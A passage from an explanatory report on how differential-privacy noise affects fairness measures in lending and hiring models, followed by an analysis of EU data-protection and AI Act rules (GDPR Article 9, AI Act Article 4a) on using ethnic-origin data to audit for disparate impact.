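The last column of the table shows the loss of precision. With groups of equal size, the true gap is the noisy gap divided by 0.462, and dividing also magnifies chance errors about 2.2 times. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs about 4.7 times as many applicants (1/0.462²) for the same precision. Noise also moves both rates closer to 50%, where chance variation is largest, which raises the figure to 4.8. With 100 women and 100 men, the standard error of the gap rises from about 7 percentage points to 15, and a gap of 20 points is no longer statistically significant.

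The errors are much larger for small minorities. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 belong to a minority, with the same selection rates of 30% and 50%. At ε = 1, about 292 people appear as members of the minority, but only 37 of them are. The uncorrected ratio is 0.96. The auditor can still correct it, but the standard error of the minority's selection rate is 33 percentage points, compared with 6 without noise. Restoring the original precision would take about 26 times as many applicants.

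Central noise reduces accuracy far less for this purpose. An organisation with the true records can count the selected members of each group and add Laplace noise, a kind of random error, to each count. At ε = 1, this changes a count by about one person on average, or two percentage points in a group of 50. However, this method requires somebody to hold a true list of who belongs to the minority.

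### Noise during training

The claim that differential privacy harms minorities comes mainly from research on central noise in model training. A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates, for each one, a change to the model that would reduce its error. The private version limits the size of each change (*clipping*) and adds random noise before updating the model.

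Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested this on several tasks in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In the most detailed experiment, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, which were still well represented. With differential privacy at an ε of about 6, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone would have left accuracy on the 8s at 93%.

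Clipping and noise together reduce accuracy on the 8s because a batch of 256 images contains only two or three of them. The network makes large errors on these images at first and needs large corrections, which clipping shrinks to about the size of the noise. The corrections for common digits are already smaller, and many images contribute corrections in the same direction.

A similar pattern appeared in a model trained to recognise gender from 29,500 photos of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones. Adding noise for privacy reduced its accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. Group size wasn't the only cause, however. A model trained with noise on nature photos still did well on reptiles, although the set contained relatively few of them.

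"Disparate impact" in the paper's title means a difference in accuracy between groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left out measures that treat one outcome as favourable, because their tasks, such as classifying people as women or men, had no such outcome. Their results therefore don't show whether a credit model trained with added noise would approve fewer minority applicants.

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, do cover selection rates. They prove that a private model and its ordinary counterpart have similar group gaps if the two models are close together. For the models they study, the possible difference shrinks in proportion to √m/n, where m is the number of values the model has to learn and n the number of training records. They calculated the limit for logistic regression at ε = 1, with 99% probability:

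| Data set | Training records | Largest possible change in the measure for selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| celebA (photos of celebrities) | 182,339 | 9.8 percentage points |
| folktables (US census survey) | 1,498,050 | 0.26 percentage points |

The measure compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate and averages the differences. A change of 9.8 points, the limit, would matter a great deal, but the observed changes were much smaller. The guarantee is useful only for datasets of about 100,000 records or more. It limits only how far the private model can differ from the ordinary one, so if the ordinary model has a large gap, the private one may too.

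This result conflicts less with the digits experiment than the two titles suggest. The digit network had 431,000 values to learn from about 55,000 images, so √m/n was roughly 350 times as large as for celebA. The distance limit also doesn't cover neural networks. Training setup matters too. Arcolezi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by de Oliveira and others in which central noise had a negligible effect on fairness once the researchers tuned the private and ordinary models separately.

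Some evidence that adding noise causes harm is weaker than it looks. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an example with 5,000 white and 500 Black defendants, in which privacy widens the gap in false positive rates from 3 to 10 percentage points. It attributes this to estimation errors 3.2 times as large for the smaller group. But ordinary sampling error already differs by that factor, the square root of ten, between groups of these sizes without added noise.

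### Noise on the group column

Local noise can have the opposite effect. In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023), Arcolezi and colleagues added noise to four sensitive columns of the training data, including the protected attribute. They tried seven local methods on three data sets and tested every model on true records. On the Adult data, at ε = 0.25, women's disparate impact ratio rose from 0.44 to about 0.48, and the model lost only about 1% of its accuracy. The new ratio is still far below four-fifths, so this small side benefit of privacy does not replace a remedy.

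Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, work out why this happens. For people with the same features, let Δ be the number of favourable outcomes minus the number of unfavourable ones in a group. They assume that the model selects a group's members if Δ is zero or more. After randomised response, the model sees on average

Δ′ = p × Δ(own group) + (1 − p) × Δ(other group)

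In the earlier example, an employer's managers had hired 80 of 100 qualified men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Δ is 60 for the men and −20 for the women, so a model given everyone's sex shortlists only men. At ε = 1, Δ′ for the women is 0.73 × (−20) + 0.27 × 60, or about 1.5, so the model shortlists qualified women too and the ratio rises from 0 to 1. At ε = 2, Δ′ for the women is still negative, and the model still shortlists only men. The outcome for women switches at ε = ln 3, the privacy level of the coin-flipping survey.

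Noise on the group column is thus a partial form of deleting it, and as ε approaches zero the two become the same. It also carries the same risk. In the lending example, women with short work histories repaid more often than similar men, and the lender approved people with a predicted repayment rate of at least 65%:

| Sex in the training data | Predicted repayment for women with short histories | Women approved | Men approved |
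|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Noisy, ε = 1 | 66% | 100% | 80% |
| Noisy, ε = 0.5 | 64% | 40% | 80% |
| Deleted | 62% | 40% | 80% |

Moderate noise is harmless here, but strong noise turns a 20-point gap in women's favour into a 40-point gap against them.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove that when the other features are unrelated to the protected attribute, noise can leave the gap between groups unchanged, shrink it or remove it, but can't reverse it. When some features are proxies for the protected attribute, noise can reverse the gap and even make it larger. In one of their artificial data sets, the gap went from 39 points against one group to 46 points against the other. Their results also assume that the historical decisions never favour one group at some feature values and the other group at different values.

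On real data from the COMPAS records, the gap in selection rates between Black defendants and others fell from 21 to 15 percentage points. In the LSAC data on American law graduates taking the bar exam, the gap between Black candidates and others fell from 13 to 9 points. The German credit data gave unstable results, which the researchers attribute to a violation of their last assumption.

Adding noise to proxies as well makes the effect stronger. *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which noise on the protected attribute alone reduced the gap in selection rates from 23 to 15 points, while noise on several sensitive attributes removed it. But if a model was already fair by some measure, noise could create a gap.

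When favourable outcomes were at least about as common as unfavourable ones, noise mainly raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate. When favourable outcomes were rare, it mainly lowered the advantaged group's rate. A lender that approves few applicants might therefore narrow the gap between men and women by refusing more men, without approving any more women.

### Choosing the noise to reduce the gap

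Randomised response adds the same noise to both groups. In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) work out which noise reduces the gap most at a given ε. For two groups, members of the larger group should report their group by a fair coin flip, and members of the smaller group should report the truth with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 0.82 at ε = 1.

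For example, if historical decisions favoured 120 of 400 women and 300 of 600 men, the gap in the data is 20 points. Ordinary randomised response at ε = 1 reduces the apparent gap to about 9 points, and the new method reduces it to 6.5. Neither method changes any past decision. The gap looks smaller because more records list the wrong sex, so the benefit depends on how a model trained on those records behaves.

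Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that a smaller gap in the data leads to a smaller gap in selection rates for certain optimal models of equal accuracy. The theorem assumes that each group's share stays the same. Their noise generally changes these shares (in the example, the share recorded as women rises from 40% to 63%), so the experiments are better evidence. On the LSAC data, with sex as the protected attribute, the method cut the gaps in selection rates and in equal opportunity nearly in half. On COMPAS at ε = 1, the gap in selection rates was still very large at 24.3 points, modestly smaller than the 26.8 points for FairProjection, a post-processing method, at the same accuracy of 68.1%.

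### Noise on other features

Adding noise to features such as income can widen or narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose that the incomes of borrowers who repay and borrowers who default follow bell curves, and that half of each sex repay. Among men, the averages are €10,000 apart and each curve has a standard deviation of €5,000. Among women, both figures are half as large. A lender with a separate cut-off for each sex can classify 84% of either group correctly. If noise with a standard deviation of €5,000 is added to everyone's income, accuracy falls to 76% for men and 67% for women, because the noise is larger relative to the differences among women. If the lender had classified women much more accurately than men before, the same noise could have narrowed the gap.

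Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, analyse such cases in general. For bell curves with the same spread for both outcomes, they measure how easily a model can separate good outcomes from bad ones in a group by

(distance between the averages)² / (8 × (variance + noise variance))

and compare the two groups' results. Depending on the averages and variances, noise makes the difference between groups grow at first, shrink steadily, or fall to zero and then grow slightly. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) also finds no fixed relationship between noise on other features and overall fairness.

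### Why the findings differ

| Study | Where the noise enters | What the researchers compare | Effect on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Training | Accuracy | Small groups usually lose most |
| Mangold and colleagues | Trained model | Several gaps, including selection rates | Limited, and smaller with more data |
| Arcolezi and colleagues (2023) | Protected attribute and three other columns | Selection rates and accuracy | Selection gaps shrink slightly; one accuracy gap grows |
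| Makhlouf and colleagues | Protected attribute, alone or with others | Selection rates and accuracy | Selection gaps shrink; accuracy gaps stay or grow |
| Nichani and colleagues | Other features | How well a model can separate outcomes | Either direction |

Much of the disagreement is about how to define fairness. In the experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues, noise often shrank the gap in selection rates between groups while the gap in accuracy stayed the same or widened. For example, a lender that approves everyone has equal selection rates, but if 80% of men and 60% of women repay, its decisions are right for 80% of the men and only 60% of the women. Noise that hides differences between applicants pushes a model towards treating everyone alike, which can equalise selection rates without making the decisions equally accurate for each group.

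The effect on a group also depends on where the noise is added. Clipping and noise during training make it harder for the model to learn from rare examples, including what distinguishes a good minority applicant from a bad one. Noise on the group column leaves the other features intact and mainly stops the model from using group membership, so it can help or hurt a group in the same way as deleting the column.

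Both effects are stronger when the groups differ in size. Suppose the hiring example had only 20 qualified women instead of 100, and the managers hired 8 of them. Δ for the women would be −4 instead of −20, and the men's Δ of 60 would outweigh it at any ε up to 2.7, so much weaker privacy would be enough to close the gap. If the women had been the better candidates, equally weak noise could have hidden their advantage.

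## Using sensitive data to measure disparate impact

To calculate its disparate impact ratio, a lender must know which group each applicant belongs to, or get the totals from someone who does. The GDPR places few restrictions on using data about sex for this, but it generally forbids the lender to process data about ethnicity. The EU published a wider exception to this ban on 24 July 2026, three days after the EEOC voted to propose ending its own collection of workforce data.

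### What Article 9 forbids

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Collecting and storing data both count as processing, so a lender without a valid exception breaks the rule as soon as it records applicants' ethnic origin, even if it never uses the data in its credit model.

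Sex and age aren't on the list, so a lender can record them under the ordinary rules. To record special category data, it needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

### Why the usual exceptions don't fit

Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions. The legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius examined the relevant ones in a 2023 article, which van Bekkum (2026) reprints in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that the GDPR hinders most organisations that want to test their AI systems for discrimination.

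Explicit consent to the use of sensitive data is valid only if people give it freely. Job applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse, and the European Data Protection Board considers consent problematic for future employees as well as current ones. An employer could instead ask rejected candidates after filling the post, but many might refuse, and those who agree may not be typical.

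Another exception covers reasons of substantial public interest. Fighting discrimination very likely qualifies, but the exception applies only where EU or national law provides for the processing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no EU country with such a law in 2023. The UK adopted one before it left the EU, and that law lets organisations use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups, as long as they don't use the data to make decisions about those individuals.

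The exception for research and statistics also depends on legislation. Germany, for example, allows such processing without consent if the benefits substantially outweigh the interests of the people whose data are used. A university studying discrimination in lending could make a good case under a law like this, but a lender would find it harder to present a routine check of its own model as research. The exception for legal claims doesn't cover routine checks, because it requires an actual or imminent dispute.

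Some equality scholars think that data protection law doesn't really prevent the use of sensitive data to measure disparate impact, and one of them wants to "myth bust" the idea that it does. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius looked for a detailed argument for this view and didn't find one.

### Guesses count too

An August 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice (case C-184/20) makes it difficult for a lender to avoid the ban by guessing ethnic origin from surnames instead of asking. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the authorities published such declarations online, including the names of spouses or partners. Article 9 doesn't list a partner's name, but readers can often infer someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing data that indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special category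 data.

In a 2023 judgment about Facebook, the Court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct. The lender therefore can't avoid the ban by showing that many of its guesses are wrong.

An ordinary customer list probably stays outside Article 9 until somebody uses it to work out ethnic origin. Almost every company has a list of surnames, and it's hard to believe that all these lists are now special category data. Once software has labelled a customer as probably of Turkish origin, the label falls within the ban. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius reach the same result from the word "revealing" in Article 9(1).

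### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provided the kind of law that the public interest exception requires. Its Article 10(5) would have let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or for assessing people's creditworthiness, process special category data to find and correct bias. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full definitions.

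Van Bekkum (2025) explained in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that limiting the exception to these providers left large gaps. If a Dutch employer rented a hiring system from a Greek company, only the Greek company could use the exception, although the employer knew far more about the applicants. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in 2023 that the Dutch dating app Breeze could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but dating apps aren't high-risk, so Article 10(5) didn't allow Breeze to use the data it needed.

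Article 10(5) was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, but it never did. The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced it with a broader Article 4a. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

| Organisation | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
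|---|---|---|
| Lender that builds its own credit model | yes | yes |
| Lender that rents a credit model | no | yes |
| Dating app | no | yes |
| Lender whose staff decide without AI | no | no |
| Journalist investigating a lender | no | no |

The fourth row is a little odd, since loan officers can discriminate too. The same gap may affect lenders that use simple software. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes basic programs, such as a spreadsheet that adds up numbers, and van Bekkum thinks it generally excludes hand-written rules too, depending on the context. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed income might therefore have no permission under Article 4a to check how its rule affects ethnic minorities.

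Article 4a also allows some deployers to examine more than the training data. For providers of high-risk systems, the exception still refers to their duty to examine the data sets used to train, validate and test a system. The wording for deployers has no such limit, so a lender can apparently test its model's decisions about real applicants. A lender that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer, so it could presumably rely on the wording for deployers.

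### Strict necessity and six conditions

An organisation may process the data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed a test of ordinary necessity, which the Council and the European Parliament made stricter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Van Bekkum draws on two Court of Justice rulings to explain what "strictly" adds. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court found a measure unnecessary because a less intrusive one could have served the same aims effectively. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it required a data retention law to have precise limits. For a lender, this means deciding in advance which biases to look for and how, using a sample where one is enough, and keeping the data only briefly.

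A small sample can be enough. Suppose the lender has 100,000 applicants, approves 60% of the majority, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 at the 5% significance level. If it can sample the two groups equally, it needs about 270 people from each. If the minority makes up 5% of applicants and the lender doesn't know who belongs to it, it has to survey about 2,900 applicants, or 3% of the total.

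Article 4a then adds six conditions:

| Condition | What it means for the lender |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | It must consider alternatives first |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | It replaces names with codes and keeps the data away from marketing and lending decisions |
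| (c) Strict controls on access, with documentation | Only authorised staff bound by confidentiality can see the data |
| (d) No transmission to other parties and no access for them | It can't pool the data with other lenders |
| (e) Deletion once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It can't keep a permanent column for ethnic origin |
| (f) Written reasons in its records of processing | It explains why it needed these data and why others wouldn't do |

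Condition (a) is easier to meet than it seems. *Synthetic* data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Generating records that reproduce the gap between ethnic groups requires a representative sample of real people whose ethnic origin is known. Van Bekkum points out that a provider may need the exception just to create the synthetic data. With anonymised records, suppression can hide a gap or create a false one.

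Condition (d) could cause more trouble. An outside auditor is usually more credible than the lender's own staff, but the text is unclear on whether a contractor who works on the lender's instructions counts as another party. Condition (e) makes regular monitoring laborious because the lender has to collect new data for each audit, though the lender can keep the totals as long as nobody can identify individuals from them.

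### A permission without a general duty

Under Article 4a, organisations "may exceptionally" process special category data. The article creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers or for providers of systems that aren't high-risk. Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data sets for bias, but the omnibus postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers can already use Article 4a to prepare.

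A lender that rents its model therefore does not breach this part of the AI Act if it chooses not to measure its disparate impact ratio. But if it has never checked the ratio, it may have trouble demonstrating that it complies with the GDPR's fairness principle.

Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground under Article 6 for providers, because Article 10(2) obliges them to examine their data. A deployer has no such obligation and would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which gives people a right to object. If many refused applicants object, the sample may no longer represent that group.

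### The argument over the exception

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of data, gave a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal on 20 January 2026. According to National Law Review, they recommended a strict necessity requirement, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. Mondaq reports that they also wanted to restrict the exception to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious".

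Legislators adopted a strict necessity requirement and all the safeguards of the old Article 10(5), but no separate test of seriousness. The wider exception applies if a bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A seriousness test would probably have made no difference for a credit model with a large ethnic gap, but it might have stopped a music app from collecting its users' religion to balance its recommendations.

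European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, has a more fundamental objection to correcting bias by technical means. Its 2021 report *Beyond Debiasing*, by Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, argues that this approach reduces social and political problems to design problems and leaves them to technology companies. A system that wrongly accuses every ethnic group of fraud equally often has a ratio of 1, but there may still be good reason to shut it down. In November 2025 EDRi also called the Commission's whole omnibus package a major rollback of digital protections.

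EDRi's argument is a good reason not to accept a high ratio as proof that a system is acceptable, but a weaker reason to withhold the data, because critics also need evidence of whom the system harms. At DUO, the Dutch student grant agency, aggregate figures on students' origins provided that evidence.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, give further reasons for caution. Thieves can steal stored data, companies may claim to be auditing when they want the data for something else, and having the data doesn't guarantee that a company can remove the bias. They admit that their opinion kept changing as they wrote. The Dutch tax administration's use of nationality data shows that misuse is a realistic worry.

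Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in favour of the exception that testing could expose discrimination and increase people's trust in AI. The case for it is strongest where discrimination works through proxies, because finding it then requires comparing the model's decisions with data on ethnic origin. However, someone other than the lender could make that comparison, using data without names.

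### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed a separate bill to amend the GDPR. The European Parliament had not settled its position on the bill by late October 2026, so Article 9 still applied in its existing form.

The Commission's bill contains an exception for special category data in the development and operation of AI. It is mainly meant for data that end up in a system despite efforts to keep them out. Developers would have to remove such data when they find them, unless this takes disproportionate effort. A lender that deliberately collects data on ethnic origin for an audit would gain little from the exception.

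A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would treat re-using personal data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose. That could make it easier for a lender to re-use old loan records in an audit, but it would not by itself lift the ban in Article 9.

### Voluntary surveys

After its decision, the lender could email applicants a survey that asks only about ethnic origin, with one link for approved applicants and another for refused ones. If the survey stores no names, internet addresses or other identifiers, the lender learns the ethnic make-up of both groups without learning anyone's origin. Article 9 doesn't apply to answers that nobody can trace, because they are anonymous, but it does apply if the lender links the answers to customer accounts or if a group is so small that its members' answers identify them.

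The weakness of surveys is that many people don't answer. In this example, 60% of approved applicants reply, but only 30% of refused ones do:

| | Majority approved | Minority approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.75 |
| People who answer | 480 of 540 (89%) | 360 of 480 (75%) | 0.84 |

The lender's ratio is above four-fifths in the survey because refused applicants are underrepresented. The lender knows how many people it refused, so it can correct for this by giving each refused applicant's answer twice the weight of an approved applicant's, which brings the ratio back to 0.75.

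The correction fails if being refused discourages one group from answering more than the other. Suppose 45% of refused majority applicants answer, but only 15% of refused minority applicants. The lender sees only that a quarter of all refused applicants answered and gives each of their answers the same weight. The corrected ratio is then 1.04, as if the minority had the advantage. Randomised response might persuade more people to answer, but it makes the estimate less precise.

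### A trusted third party

Some organisations already lawfully hold data on people's origins. A lender can send its decisions to a national statistics office, which matches them with its own records and returns only the approval rate for each group. The office does, however, learn who applied for a loan and who was refused.

Article 9 still applies to the office, which needs authority under national law, but not to the lender if the totals are anonymous. Van Bekkum thinks condition (d) of the AI Act's exception lets companies receive anonymised data from bodies such as statistics offices, though it rules out platforms for sharing sensitive data.

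Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If the lender asks for the number of minority applicants among 1,000 people and then among 999 of them, the difference reveals whether the person left out belongs to the minority. The office can prevent this by refusing overlapping requests, withholding small numbers or adding noise.

The results also depend on how accurately the office matches records and on the categories it uses. An office that records where people's parents were born can report on migration background, but it will miss discrimination against Roma families who have lived in the country for centuries. If it matches some decisions to the wrong people at random, the gap between groups will look smaller than it is.

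The legal status of the file the lender sends could change. The lender would normally replace names with codes, but the office must be able to identify people to match the records. The Council of the EU's (2026) revised compromise on the GDPR bill includes a paragraph to clarify how the rules on pseudonymised data apply when the recipient can identify people.

### Encrypted computation

Cryptography can remove much of the need to trust a third party. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed using *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. In their design, a company and a regulator can check a model, or train one that meets a limit on gaps between groups, without either seeing anyone's protected attribute.

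The basic trick is to split each answer into two numbers that are meaningless on their own. Let 1 stand for a member of the minority and 0 for everyone else. Each applicant's device picks a random number from 0 to 999 for the lender. It sends the regulator the answer minus that number, adding 1,000 if the result is negative. For three approved applicants, this might look as follows:

| Applicant | True answer | Lender receives | Regulator receives |
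|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 417 | 584 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 918 |
| C | 1 | 905 | 96 |
| Total | 2 | 1,404 | 1,598 |

The two totals add up to 3,002. The last three digits, 002, give the number of minority applicants among those approved. This works for up to 999 people, and a larger range of random numbers allows more. Repeating the sum for all applicants gives the minority's approval rate. In this simple version the regulator must know which applicants the lender approved, but more elaborate methods can hide that too.

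The count is exact, unlike one with added noise, but people still have to state their ethnic origin, so answers can be missing or false. The secrecy also depends on the lender and the regulator keeping their numbers separate, because they could combine them to recover every answer.

For that reason, encryption probably doesn't avoid Article 9. The applicants' answers are special category data when their devices process them, and the two parties together hold enough to reconstruct the answers. A court might decide that one party's random-looking numbers are anonymous if that party has no realistic way of getting the other party's numbers, but a lender would be unwise to assume this. It can more safely present encryption as one of the "state-of-the-art" measures in condition (b).

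### Guessing from names and places

American lenders often estimate ethnic origin from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with a certain surname who belong to each group, then adjusts this for where the applicant lives:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all groups must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname belong to a minority, and 10% of the minority but only 2% of the majority live in the applicant's district. The two products are 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, so the probability that the applicant belongs to the minority is 0.06/0.068, or 88%. The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

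This method doesn't require applicants to answer any questions, but it gives the lender an estimate of ethnic origin for every named person. After C-184/20, the lender should assume that Article 9 applies in full. The method also needs good surname reference data, which are harder to find in countries such as France, where the census doesn't ask about ethnic origin.

Wrong guesses can shrink or widen the measured gap. Take a lender with 800 majority and 200 minority applicants:

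| | Approval rate, majority | Approval rate, minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Guesses put 10% of the majority and 20% of the minority in the wrong group at random | 79% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Guesses miss only 40 minority applicants, 80% of whom the lender approved | 80% | 55% | 0.69 |

The last row could arise if people from mixed or long-settled families have surnames more typical of the majority and also get loans more easily. An auditor using randomised response knows the error rate and can correct for it, but with surnames someone has to estimate the errors by asking at least a sample of people about their origin, which again requires consent or another exception.

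Even a correct record of someone's family background may not establish their ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice held that ethnic origin can't be determined from a single criterion because it depends on several factors, some objective and some subjective. Self-reported origin fits this definition better than a surname does, but a prejudiced loan officer may see people differently from how they see themselves.

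A less intrusive version uses only applicants' districts and published figures on the ethnic makeup of each district. If the lender approves 78% of applicants in districts where the minority makes up 10% of residents, and 74% where it makes up 30%, extending a straight line through these points to 0% and 100% gives estimated approval rates of 80% for the majority and 60% for the minority. No applicant receives an ethnic label, so the argument that Article 9 doesn't apply is stronger, though the Court's broad reading leaves some doubt. The estimate is correct only if each group's approval rate is the same in every district. If districts with larger minorities are also poorer, and the lender refuses poor applicants of every origin more often, the method attributes an effect of income to ethnicity. A district's loan applicants can also differ a good deal from its residents, whom the published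 figures describe.
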